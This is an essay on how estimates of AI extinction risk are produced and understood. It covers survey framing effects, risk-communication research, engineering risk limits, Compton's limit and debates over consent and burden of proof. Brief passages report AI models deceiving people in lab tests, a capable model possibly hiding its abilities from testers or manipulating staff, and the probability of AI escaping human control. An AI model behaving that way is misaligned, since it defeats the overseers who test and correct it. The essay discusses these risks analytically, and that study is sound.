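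The workshop's participants saw more promise in using several models side by side. Two models may give different estimates of a risk but show the same precaution reducing it most. In the five-step chain, a safeguard that halves the chance of one step halves the total probability, whether that is 0.24% or 59%. A government could therefore work out which of two safeguards to adopt first without knowing the probability of extinction, as long as the chain includes the main routes to it. This comparison would not show whether the remaining risk was small enough to accept.

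## How do lay readers understand these numbers?

Most people who hear that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone will never learn how anyone arrived at the figure. Its effect on their opinions depends on what they take 10% to mean. A survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside its 2022 tournament gives the clearest sign that many people attach numbers to this risk only loosely.

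### One group, two answers

The institute asked 912 college graduates, mostly from Britain and the United States, to give probabilities in percent. Their median estimate for AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 2%, between the superforecasters' and the AI experts' medians.

In a follow-up, the institute first showed people from the same sample ten examples of chances, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Participants then filled in the X in a "1-in-X" chance. The median for extinction caused by AI was now 1 in 30 million.

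An answer of 1 in 30 million is 600,000 times lower than an answer of 2%. With eight billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction means an expected loss of 160 million lives, while a chance of 1 in 30 million means about 270. At 1 in 30 million, extinction by AI would be a hundred times less likely than one person's death from lightning.

Estimates of AI risk relative to total extinction risk changed much less. The median for extinction from any cause was 5% in the first survey and 1 in 15 million in the second, and the median for AI was 40% of that figure in the first and half of it in the second. Many participants probably had a rough idea of how AI compares with other dangers and a feeling that extinction is very unlikely, but no number in mind until someone asked for one.

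The institute changed the form of the answer and the examples at the same time, so nobody can tell which change mattered. A proper test would need four groups, and the surveys covered only two.

| | No examples of rare events | Examples of rare events |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in percent | 2% | Not asked |
| Answer as "1 in X" | Not asked | 1 in 30 million |

Either change, the "1 in X" format or the examples, could have had a large effect. The percentages people meet in daily life mostly lie between 1 and 99, so someone who thinks extinction is extremely unlikely may write 1% because it is the smallest number that comes to mind. Expressing 1 in 30 million as a percentage would mean writing 0.0000033%. With "1 in X", people can make the risk ten times smaller by adding a zero, and they know the form from lotteries. But the examples might have been enough on their own. Someone told that the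 risk of death by lightning is 1 in 300,000 has to answer in the millions if they think extinction is much less likely.

If the examples mattered most, people who read that the lightning risk is 0.0003% should give tiny probabilities even when they answer in percent. If the form mattered most, answering "1 in X" should produce tiny probabilities even among people who have seen only common chances, such as 1 in 6 for a roll of a die. The lower figure is not necessarily more accurate than the 2%. The examples showed people what small probabilities look like, but they may also have led people to group extinction with freak accidents.

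An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. But even if the second method lowered the experts' median by a factor of 600 instead of 600,000, it would still fall from 3% to 1 in 20,000.

The institute set out plans to study the problem in a post written with Avital Morris. People tend to treat a very small probability as zero until someone asks them to think about it, and then they overrate it. The institute wanted to find out whether good forecasters give consistent answers about tiny probabilities, and whether those answers are accurate in simulated worlds where researchers know the truth. It also proposed asking people whether a risk is higher or lower than a familiar one, such as being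 struck by lightning. That could help, but the familiar risk might itself pull answers down, as the examples in the 2022 survey may have done, so researchers would also have to vary it. In September 2024 the institute's research director, Ezra Karger, still said in an interview that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains" (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*).

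Pollsters should therefore be careful with any single public estimate of the chance of AI extinction. A newspaper could truthfully report that educated people see a 2% chance that AI will end humanity, or that they consider it less likely than a given baby becoming president. A poll that asked each form of the question to a random half of its sample would at least show how much the wording affected the answers.

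### Ten percent of what?

The survey concerned numbers that people produced themselves, but people also misread numbers that others give them, even in weather forecasts. In *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (2005), the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues asked pedestrians in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York what a 30% chance of rain means. Meteorologists mean that it rains on about three in ten of the days that follow conditions like today's. New York was the only city where a majority chose this reading. In each of the four European cities, people judged it the least suitable of the options. They preferred the reading that it would rain for 30% of the time, followed by the reading that it would rain over 30% of the area.

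The forecast leaves out its reference class, so listeners supply one. Someone who has never been told what the percentage refers to could reasonably guess that a 30% chance of rain means rain over 30% of the area. New Yorkers may have done better because they had lived with rain probabilities for decades, though the cities also differ in other ways.

"A 10% chance of human extinction" also leaves out its reference class, and the speaker can't point to a set of similar cases, as a weather forecaster can with days like tomorrow. A listener who takes a chance of rain to mean rain over part of a region might think that AI will kill 10% of people. That would be about 800 million deaths, which is close to the Forecasting Research Institute's threshold for a catastrophe but very different from extinction. Another listener might think that 10% of experts expect extinction, especially if the same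 sentence mentions a survey. The rain study makes such mistakes plausible, but it doesn't show how many people make them about AI.

### Percentages or frequencies

One common remedy is to replace the percentage with a frequency, such as "1 time in 10", because a frequency suggests a set of cases. Some psychologists have argued that people find frequencies easier to understand. But according to Raftery's *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014), Joslyn and Nichols found in 2009 that people understood a weather forecast better as a probability ("10% chance") than as a frequency ("1 time in 10"). Earlier research had pointed the other way, so the best format may depend on the subject. Frequencies might be confusing for tomorrow's weather because tomorrow happens only once, and human extinction could also happen only once.

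In another of the group's experiments, participants had to decide whether to issue a warning for winds above 20 knots. They made few errors when given the probability that the wind would be *above* 20 knots, and far more when given the probability that it would be *below* 20 knots, although subtracting either number from 100% gives the other. Raftery reports that matching the wording to the task made a much bigger difference than choosing between percentages and frequencies. By this logic, someone deciding whether a risk is too high should be given the chance of disaster rather than the chance of survival. The plane question does this by giving the chance of a crash to a listener who has to decide whether to board.

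*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) suggests that frequencies may be more useful than percentages for probabilities below 1%, where percentages need decimals. But it warns against comparing "1 in X" figures with different denominators. Readers may think a 1 in 700 chance is a greater risk than a 1 in 500 chance because 700 is the larger number.

It is hard to present a 10% probability of AI extinction alongside an aviation crash rate of about 0.00001% per flight, because few people can picture so small a percentage. Writing the figures as "1 in 10" and "1 in 10 million" gives them different denominators, which makes them harder to compare. "1 million in 10 million" and "1 in 10 million" are easy to compare, but the first suggests that the AI figure comes from counting 10 million cases of advanced AI.

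A change of format can mislead even experienced newspaper readers. *High Chances and Close Margins* compared forecasts given as a chance, such as a team's probability of winning, with equivalent forecasts given as an expected margin, such as the number of points it should win by. Across five studies, people who saw the chance tended to think the favourite more likely to win than people who saw the margin did. An engineer could describe the same steel rod as having a 7 in 100,000 chance of failing this year or as being able to hold 19 kilonewtons more than the expected load. A forecaster of AI extinction can only give a chance, because nobody can say by what margin humanity is expected to survive.

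### Would words be safer?

If people misread percentages, describing extinction as "unlikely but possible" might seem more honest. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, tested how well such words communicate probability, analyzing responses from 1,202 adults in Canada and the United States. Participants saw a table of NATO's probability terms, in which "unlikely" means 10% to 40% and "likely" means 60% to 90%, but some of those who would get a forecast in words saw the table without the numbers.

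Participants then read about a made-up humanitarian crisis with 1,000 displaced civilians. An intelligence analyst predicted that half of the civilians would survive or, in other versions, that half would die. Depending on the group, the forecast expressed the probability of this outcome as a word, a numerical range or both. Participants estimated the probability that the analyst had in mind. The results are for the 902 people who had seen the full table.

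| Form of the forecast | Best estimate fell in the intended range | Best estimate was about 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Word only | 40% | 37% |
| Word and range | 69% | 9% |
| Range only | 69% | 6% |

Participants given a probability word without a number barely distinguished "unlikely" from "likely", and the median estimate for both was at or near 50%. Many of them may have meant "I don't know" by 50%. The word "half" may also have drawn some answers toward 50%, since it was the only quantity in the sentence they read. About one in ten people in this group answered 50% and said that the analyst could not have meant anything higher or lower, which Mandel and Irwin take as a sign that some people don't connect probability words with numbers at all.

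Adding a verbal description to the numerical range didn't help, so the researchers question the common advice to give both. But even with numbers, nearly a third of the adults who read a range such as "10% - 40%" gave a best estimate outside it. They had all passed an attention check, and the forecast stayed on the screen while they answered. People with better number skills, better verbal reasoning and more willingness to consider opposing views did somewhat better.

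Vague words would not protect the public from misunderstanding an extinction estimate. If a researcher says "unlikely", many listeners might think the odds are about even, whether the researcher believes the probability is 10% or one in a million.

### When a forecast sounds like advice

Readers also infer different recommendations from words and numbers. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) reports two experiments, with 258 and 601 participants, in which people imagined consulting a financial adviser about a company's stock. In the first experiment, the adviser said that a large rise was "unlikely" or had "about a 20% chance", or that it was "likely" or had "about a 70% chance". The second experiment used 25% and 75%. Participants read that they had followed the forecast, learned whether the price had risen or fallen, and rated the adviser's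 accuracy, responsibility for the result and trustworthiness. The researchers combined these ratings into a credibility score.

When a stock rose despite a low forecast probability, an adviser who had given the probability as a number kept more credibility than one who had said "unlikely". The difference was large, at 0.96 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.80 in the second. When the stock fell, as the forecast had suggested, the adviser who had said "unlikely" had more credibility, by 0.80 and 0.46 standard deviations. For high probabilities, using words or numbers made no difference to credibility.

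Collins and Mandel explain this by what each phrase draws attention to. "Unlikely" draws attention to the rise not happening and sounds like advice to stay away, while "a 20% chance" draws attention to the rise, even though 20% means a rise is improbable. The advice is therefore less clear with the number, and the adviser gets less blame or credit for it. Participants seemed to judge the adviser mainly by whether the implied advice had turned out to be right. Once the researchers controlled for this, a standard measure of the forecast's accuracy was almost unrelated to credibility.

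By this account, a low probability given as a number, such as a 10% chance of extinction, points towards extinction even though survival is nine times as likely. Listeners may hear it as a warning or even a demand to stop. Hinton replied to Huang that he was pointing to a serious risk and not predicting anything specific, which suggests that some speakers intend it that way. The experiments also suggest that if 2036 arrives without a disaster, people might give less credit to someone who said "10%" than to someone who called extinction "unlikely", even if both meant the same thing. This is a guess, since losing money on a stock is a mild outcome and participants heard from only one adviser about one stock.

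Collins and Mandel recommend that experts separate forecasts from advice, giving forecasts as numbers and advice as reasoned arguments. For AI, this would separate the claim that extinction has a 10% chance from the claim that such a chance is unacceptable. The plane question combines the two, because the listener's refusal to board is already a decision.

### Does admitting uncertainty lower trust?

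*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), by van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, reports four experiments and a field experiment on the BBC News website that tested whether people trust figures and their sources less when told the figures are uncertain. Participants read short news-style texts on subjects including climate change and immigration. Some versions gave a figure alone, while others added a numerical range or a statement that the figure was uncertain. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figures and in the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. Their existing opinions affected how much they trusted the facts but not how they responded to the uncertainty, which is encouraging for a subject as divisive as AI.

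Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) got a similar result in a much larger survey experiment on Covid-19 figures, with 10,519 participants. Their paper, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, reports that adding a numerical range may slightly lower trust in the number but does not affect trust in its source.

Earlier studies were less reassuring. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reviews research on how people responded when a government gave a range for an environmental health risk. Across several studies, 25% to 49% of participants took the range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as a sign of the opposite. In small focus groups on breast cancer screening, a confidence interval confused women with less education and reduced their trust in the information, while women with more education generally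 wanted to see it. A range also means more work for readers because, as Raftery points out, adding one to a best estimate triples how many numbers they have to take in.

All these ranges differed from those that forecasters might put around an extinction probability. A range for the number of migrants or Covid cases surrounds a real quantity that better data could measure more precisely, whereas "somewhere between 1% and 30%" surrounds a probability for an event that will happen once or not at all. Readers might mistake the 1% to 30% range for a survey's margin of error, or remember only the 30%. Hinton's remark that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate" is a verbal caveat without a range, which is closer to the kind that reduced trust most in the experiments by van der Bles and colleagues.

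Some loss of trust would be justified here. If people rely less on the 10% after learning that it is one researcher's judgement, they have understood it better. These studies show that people can trust a number a little less without turning against the person who gave it.

### What the public says about AI

Before the arguments of autumn 2026, few people named AI unprompted as a likely cause of human extinction. In the summer of 2024, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to list the three things most likely to wipe out humanity in the next 100 years. After weighting the answers to match the population, it estimated that 9% of British adults would mention AI, compared with 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, 37% for pandemics, and about 25% for asteroids and other cosmic events.

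The form of the question mattered here too. In a 2023 YouGov poll, British people could choose up to three possible causes of extinction from a list, and about 17% chose AI or robots. The share naming climate change moved the other way, to 38% in the YouGov poll. Rethink Priorities suggests that some people may never have considered AI until they saw it on the list, or may have thought of it but feared looking silly. Neither poll asked how likely extinction was, so someone who named AI might still have put the risk close to zero.

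An earlier survey by Rethink Priorities asked Americans for the probability of extinction from AI before 2100. The median answer was about 15%, although the most common was about 1%. That median is more than seven times the college graduates' 2%, even though both groups gave ordinary percentages.

The highest estimates come from an audience at Harvard University. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke there for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put counterarguments to him in a conversation of about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions afterwards. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results of identical surveys taken before and after the event. About 180 people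 attended, and the researchers could match both sets of answers for 89 of them.

| Who answered | How they answered | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| College graduates, 2022 tournament survey | Percent | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 2% |
| The same sample, follow-up | "1 in X", after examples | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 1 in 30 million |
| Americans surveyed by Rethink Priorities | Percent | Extinction from AI before 2100 | About 15% |
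| Harvard audience, before the talk | One of seven ranges | Extinction or equally severe disempowerment | 40% to 60% |
| Harvard audience, afterwards | One of seven ranges | Extinction or equally severe disempowerment | 60% to 80% |

The Harvard figures are very weak evidence about the public, because the respondents had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and nearly half said they already knew a great deal about the subject or were experts. The question included disempowerment and had no deadline, and respondents were asked to assume that AI companies would carry on largely without outside interference. AI researchers had given a median answer of 5% in 2023 to a similar question that did not include this assumption.

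The answer ranges may also have pushed the estimates up. Five of the seven lay entirely above 20%, and the lowest, "Under 5%", covered everything from impossible to just under 1 in 20. Kestin and Soares counted each answer as the midpoint of its range, so they recorded anyone who believed the risk was one in a million as saying 2.5%. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people chose the same range both times. Kestin and Soares summarise the change as a rise in the median from 50% to 70%, which overstates how far opinions moved because the median jumped one whole range.

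Answers changed most among people who had known little about the subject. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine chose a higher range afterwards and none chose a lower one. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none went up and two went down, too few to establish a trend. People also became more confident in their answers, particularly the newcomers. This added confidence is somewhat suspect, because the hour of discussion gave them arguments but none of the accident records or test results that engineers use to narrow a range. Some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, even in an anonymous poll. Without a comparison group that heard a sceptical talk, we can't tell how much of the shift was due to these particular arguments.

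People do not seem to need a high probability of extinction to want action. A 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 American voters, cited by Kestin and Soares, found that 70% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, only about 40% agreed. The statement gave no probability, so a voter could agree with it while thinking the risk was 15%, 2% or far lower.

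### A judgement or a measurement?

Experiments have shown that the form of a question can enormously change the numbers people give, but not which part of the form is responsible. They have also shown that listeners supply their own reference class when none is given. The more worrying possibility for the plane comparison is that people mistake an expert's judgement for a measured rate. There are reasons to suspect this. Watson described people making a similar mistake with safety analyses, and Collins and Mandel cite research in which people took a precise number as a sign of expertise, unless they thought the precision was unwarranted. But none of the experiments above gave people an expert's extinction probability and asked how they thought the expert had arrived at it.

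Lester Holt's refusal to board the plane doesn't show whether people understand the number either. Refusing makes sense whether the engineers have counted crashes or only have a hunch that the wings are unsafe, so people who understand the number and people who misunderstand it will give the same answer.

A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could show people a short news item in which an expert puts the chance of extinction at 1% or 10%, and add the plane comparison to half the copies. They would then ask readers where they think the number came from, how far apart they expect two experts' answers to be, and whether governments should restrict AI. If the comparison made more readers say that the expert had worked from past cases, it would be misleading them about the evidence. If it only increased support for restrictions, readers might just have understood how large a 10% risk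 is.

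## Is it fair to use the engineering comparison in public?

People who compare AI with an unsafe plane usually know that there are no past AI extinctions to count. They argue that every industry that can kill people limits the risk it will accept, and that a 10% chance of killing everyone is far above any such limit. Critics reply that the comparison makes a guess sound like an engineer's calculation.

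### A refinery's risk matrix

The most detailed defence is a 2025 essay by a former ExxonMobil reliability engineer, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Industrial engineers sort dangers on a *risk matrix*, a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. They state likelihood per year and usually round it to a power of ten so they can compare hundreds of risks. In the engineer's invented examples, a steam valve that scalds a worker rates 1 in 10 and a gas leak that poisons an operator rates 1 in 10,000. The colour of each square shows how urgent the problem is. A company may tolerate an orange risk under close watch until it finishes repairs, but it may shut the whole plant if it cannot reduce a red risk even temporarily.

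The engineer roughly estimates that well-run American oil and gas companies routinely accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of one death from a single source. The average American runs about the same risk of dying in a car crash. Some activities are allowed more risk. The engineer writes that NASA accepts up to a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew on a mission, and that everyone involved knows the danger. Companies are much stricter when an accident could poison a nearby city. They want several layers of protection, and they don't start if they can't guarantee the required level of safety.

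The engineer then tries to place AI on the matrix. The engineer thinks extinction is extremely likely, but uses the median estimate of 5% to 10% from AI Impacts' 2023 survey, and finds that the matrix needs extending to fit it. The essay argues that a mature industry would stop work immediately and keep its most senior experts on the problem until their estimates of the risk had fallen enormously.

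According to the essay, the comparison is loose. The survey figure covers a whole field rather than one project, and it is not a yearly risk. It also leaves out the benefits of AI and the lives of future people. Spread evenly over a century, the survey's 5% is about 1 in 2,000 a year, only five times the refinery's limit. But that limit is for one death, and extinction would mean eight billion. Scaled in proportion, the limit would be about 1 in 80 trillion a year. Nobody could show that any activity meets that standard, so strict proportion is unworkable, but 1 in 2,000 a year exceeds even the limit for a single worker.

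### Compton's limit

The essay's most extreme benchmark comes from the Manhattan Project. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether an atomic explosion could fuse the nitrogen in the air and ignite the whole atmosphere. The engineer quotes a passage saying that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, decided he would quit if the chance was above 3 in a million. A 5% risk is more than 16,000 times as high.

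The story is poorly sourced. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* traces it to a magazine feature about a conversation with Compton, which the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959, 14 years after the first test. Buck wrote that he would not have gone ahead if the chances of ignition were more than "approximately three in one million", and that calculation put them slightly lower. Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, repeated the figure in 1975. Hans Bethe, who had led the project's theoretical division, answered that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible."

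Horgan reports in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, which includes a 1991 interview with Bethe, that Bethe also said Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. Bethe recalled working on the problem soon after Teller raised it and finding the reaction incredibly unlikely. A colleague's better calculations later settled the question, but Bethe said Compton had seen neither set of calculations.

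The number has also changed in retelling, and the highest version is 90 times the lowest. Horgan gives it as 1 in 3 million, as does a 2025 news report, *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence or risk it*. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives 3 in 100,000 and calls the story apocryphal.

In their 1946 report, the physicists argued that the air would always lose more energy to radiation than the reactions could supply. Their argument relied on a safety margin, like the strength of a steel rod minus the load on it, rather than a probability. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, points out that the report still called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. He concludes that the people in charge did not know the test was safe. Bethe, however, said that he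 had been completely certain.

Compton's limit can still serve as a moral example, because a person can believe that 3 in a million is too high a chance of ending all life whether or not Compton said so. But the story is not a precedent for putting a reliable number on an extinction risk. The physicists could also calculate from known laws of nature, which AI researchers cannot do.

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants AI companies to produce such a calculation anyway. He and three of his students use the name *Compton constant* for the probability that powerful AI will escape human control. They hope to estimate it from how well weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones. Other researchers could repeat the experiments, so the result would be closer to an engineer's figure than a survey median is. It would still require extrapolation to systems nobody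 has tested.

The constant would not be an extinction probability either, since people might survive losing control. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* adds that the constant covers only one occasion, so the total risk also depends on the number of occasions. If the constant were 1% and companies took that risk once a month, the chance of still being in control after five years would be 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%.

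### Borrowed authority

Shendruk objects that an expert's extinction probability rests on reputation instead of data, so the public has to trust the expert rather than the method. The plane comparison makes this problem worse because it presents AI researchers as the engineers who built the plane. Passengers trust engineers they have never met because manufacturers test parts, regulators check the results and investigators publish the causes of crashes, but nothing similar supports the 10% figure.

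Engineers can also be held to account for their numbers. After *Challenger*, an official inquiry compared the managers' figure with launch records and test results. No one could hold an inquiry after an extinction, and if humanity is still here in 2036, a person who put the risk at 10% can fairly answer that survival was always the more likely outcome.

Shendruk also suspects that somebody profits when AI insiders warn of extinction, because the warnings distract people from harm that AI is already doing. She cites a database of more than 1,600 incidents. In one, scammers used deepfakes of the Canadian prime minister to take nearly $1 million from an 86-year-old woman. Harford likewise observes that people often make predictions to get attention or build a reputation. Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster, used ideas borrowed from Isaac Newton. His method did not work especially well,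 but he advertised his successes heavily.

Harford doubts that trading p(doom) figures is a good way to start a conversation about regulating AI. Even an accurate number can leave the important question unanswered. He describes planners at a mainframe maker who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but gave little thought to what kind of machine would supply it. Even a perfect forecast of demand could have left them unprepared for laptops.

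These are good reasons to ask where a speaker's number came from, but weaker reasons to think it too high, since someone who wants attention can also be right. Shendruk goes too far when she writes that expert guesses are no better than anyone else's. AI experts have predicted the pace of AI progress better than the general public, although that is only weak evidence that they are right about extinction.

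### Where AI differs from a plane

Häggström imagines a taxi driver who, annoyed at having to wait for a lifting bridge, asks the family in the back whether he should try to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Häggström compares this with the decision that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, faced in August 2025 over whether to release the AI model GPT-5. He names three differences: the taxi's risk is known, the possible gains and losses from AI are vastly greater, and the driver asks the people he would endanger. He argues that all three give Altman a stronger duty to hold back.

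It is doubtful that uncertainty alone should make people more alarmed, because an unknown risk may be lower than they fear as well as higher. But uncertainty makes waiting more valuable if people can learn something in the meantime. For example, a passenger who hears that engineers disagree about whether a plane's wing is safe has a good reason to ask for an inspection, but a weaker reason to give up flying.

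The warning is stronger when consent is considered, because airline passengers have bought a ticket, while AI companies have not asked eight billion people whether they want to take part. But Häggström concedes that the medical rule of informed consent is hard to apply here. Giving everyone a veto would block all large projects and stop technological progress, but without a veto people could not opt out, and the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks "informed consent" is then the wrong name. Häggström asks instead for democratic consent from voters who understand the issue. People who live under flight paths already have a similar arrangement. They never agreed individually to the risk of a plane falling on them, but they can vote for the governments that regulate airlines.

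The scale of the loss also strengthens the comparison. A plane crash leaves relatives to grieve and investigators and other airlines to learn from it, whereas extinction would leave no one. Häggström calculates that even a one in a million chance of killing everyone means 8,000 expected deaths. He does not treat this as conclusive, because philosophers and economists disagree about whether to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses. That doubt is reasonable at one in a million, but 10% is not a tiny probability.

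The benefits of AI count against the warning. A passenger who refuses to board misses a trip. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that people who refuse to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) may be giving up their best chance of a much longer life. He compares the choice to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, since about 170,000 people die every day. In his simplest model, people now have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence succeeded, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone immediately, building it raises life expectancy when:

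(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, so *x* < 97%

The 97% depends on the assumed 1,400 years of remaining life, a figure with no more of a track record behind it than the 10%. If success extended the average remaining life from 40 years to only 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. Yet adding just four and a half years would be enough to justify a 10% risk. That is a strange result for a gamble with the whole species, and it follows from treating extinction as eight billion separate deaths. Bostrom acknowledges that the paper considers only the interests of people alive now and leaves future generations for later work.

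Bostrom also considers waiting. A person with an average of 40 years left has roughly a 2.5% chance of dying in any given year. Suppose the risk from AI is 10% today. Launching now gives that person a 90% chance of reaching the new era. Waiting a year is better only if safety research cuts the risk below about 7.7%, because the person must survive both the year and the launch (0.975 × 0.923 ≈ 0.90). Waiting can therefore be the better choice, and in Bostrom's model the best choice for many settings is to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully.

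In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström replies that Bostrom never mentions consent and ignores what people want. He guesses that most people, if offered a life of 1,000 years in exchange for even a 1% chance that AI kills them in 2030, would think the question mad. He has no survey to support this. But a patient can refuse surgery that would probably lengthen their life, and it would be odd if humanity collectively had less right to refuse.

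Avoiding the risk is also harder than the plane comparison suggests. No individual can opt out of a world that contains superintelligence, which makes the imposed risk worse. But if one company stops, its competitors may continue the work, and the other dangers to humanity remain. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Häggström cites, would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction from continued AI development because AI might save humanity from something else. He calls this limit his "Faust parameter".

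Finally, the 10% covers the whole field of AI, while a passenger's risk comes from one plane. If the 10% came from 50 separate, equally dangerous releases of AI models, each would carry a risk of about 1 in 475, which is lower than the limit NASA accepts for a crew. Häggström warns against judging releases one at a time because the risks add up. If every company considered 2% acceptable for every new model, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. Aviation regulators avoid this problem by starting with a limit on the total risk for the whole plane, but nobody has set such a limit for AI.

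| Limit | What could be lost | Highest acceptable chance | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas companies, according to MIRI's engineer | One life | About 1 in 10,000 | One source of risk, for a year |
| NASA, according to the same engineer | A crew | 1 in 270 | One mission |
| Compton, as Buck reported it | All life on Earth | About 3 in a million | The atomic bomb project |
| Aaronson, cited by Häggström | Humanity | 2% | Continued AI development |
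| Bostrom's simplest model | Everyone alive | 97% | Building superintelligence now instead of never |

The limits on acceptable risk of everyone dying range from 3 in a million to 97%. Engineering practice can't settle which is right, because people who set safety limits for refineries and airlines have never had to weigh everyone's death against a cure for ageing.

### How much belief does the warning need?

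The plane comparison fails as a claim about evidence, but it can still show that the risk is unacceptable, even if the 10% is inaccurate. MIRI's engineer points out that the risk would still be extraordinary if it were several orders of magnitude lower. At 1 in 10,000, a thousandth of Hubinger's figure, the expected loss would be 800,000 lives. Listeners therefore only have to believe that the risk isn't tiny, even if they doubt Hubinger's number.

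Häggström supports that belief with three claims. A machine could far surpass people in the abilities needed to take over the world, because evolution is unlikely to have reached the limit of intelligence. Companies could build such a machine fairly soon. And unless they take care to prevent it, its goals may differ from ours. Extinction also requires a fourth step, that the machine would then kill everyone. Someone who gives each step only a 10% chance, assuming the ones before it, gets 1 in 10,000. To get a lower number, a sceptic has to give at least one step less than a 10% chance.

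Critics can reply that almost any invented danger, such as an alien invasion, would pass this test if someone split it into similar steps. So the belief must also have reasons behind it. Shendruk and Huang disagree with Hinton about whether it does, because they consider the estimate unsupported as well as imprecise. Häggström can point to laboratory tests in which AI models deceived people or pursued goals that their developers had tried to remove. Nobody has comparable findings about aliens. The tests are evidence for the third claim, about goals, but much weaker evidence on whether everyone would die.

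The acceptability claim therefore also needs some evidence, though far less than an engineer needs for a failure rate. A passenger who smells smoke may reasonably leave the plane without knowing how often smoke leads to a crash. Someone who had a bad dream about the flight can leave too, but the dream is not a good reason to make everyone else get off.

### Who has to prove what?

An engineer who can't put an upper limit on a risk doesn't certify the design. By this standard, uncertainty about extinction weakens the case for building the AI. Häggström holds that developers must show convincingly that the risk is small before they release a model.

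Häggström argues that their present tests can't do this. No finite set of tests covers every situation a model will meet, and a model capable enough to be dangerous may also be able to hide its abilities from the testers. Staff have to run the model to test it, which already exposes them to any ability it has to manipulate them. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI said the model was "probably not yet capable of" copying itself and gathering resources on its own, and asked for further research. OpenAI released the model anyway, which reminds Häggström of the Manhattan Project report. Neither GPT-4 nor GPT-5, which OpenAI released the day after the date on Häggström's paper, caused such a disaster, but someone who put the risk of each release at 1% would also have expected none.

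The obvious objection is that no new technology could meet such a standard. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need about 30,000 trials without a failure to show that a risk is below 1 in 10,000. The builders of the first aircraft had nowhere near that many, and if regulators had demanded them, aviation would have no safety record today. A ban also does harm, including the loss of any lives the technology would have saved. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions.

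Supporters of the engineer's rule can answer that the burden should grow with the worst outcome. An early aircraft could kill its pilot and a few people below, and its builders could then make a better one. But supporters need a way to decide which worst outcomes count. MIRI's engineer explains that engineers consider only *credible* scenarios, which at a chemical plant include a reactor explosion but not a meteor strike. The essay then treats extinction as credible because many people acknowledge it. Most of the argument depends on that step, which critics reject.

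A fairer rule would split the burden of proof. People who warn of a danger would have to describe how it could happen and give evidence that this is plausible. Developers would then have to show that they had prevented it. Physicists did roughly this when they assessed whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere and whether the Brookhaven collider was safe, and neither project needed 30,000 trials. The rule would not affect most technologies, including most AI, because nobody has described a plausible way for something like a spam filter to cause human extinction. It might still amount to a ban on the most advanced systems for many years, if no company can show convincingly that it has prevented the danger.

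MIRI's engineer would like companies to publish at least their *residual risk*, the risk that remains after all precautions, and knew of no major AI company that had done so. The engineer roughly estimates that an international ban on superintelligence might cut the risk by a factor of ten to a hundred, and a huge investment in safety research by another factor of ten. Starting from 5%, the best case would still be about 50 in a million, some 17 times Compton's limit.

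### What research on comparisons has found

Companies have long used risk comparisons to calm people. *Risk Communication, Risk Statistics, and Risk Comparisons* (Covello, Sandman and Slovic, 1988), a manual for chemical plant managers, advises against most of them. Its chapter *Purposes for Providing Risk Comparisons* sorts comparisons into five ranks by how acceptable the public should find them. The first rank includes comparing a risk with an official standard or with other estimates of the same risk. Comparing the risks of acting and not acting comes second. Comparisons between unrelated risks come last, such as telling people at a public meeting that the factory's fumes are less dangerous than their drive to the meeting.

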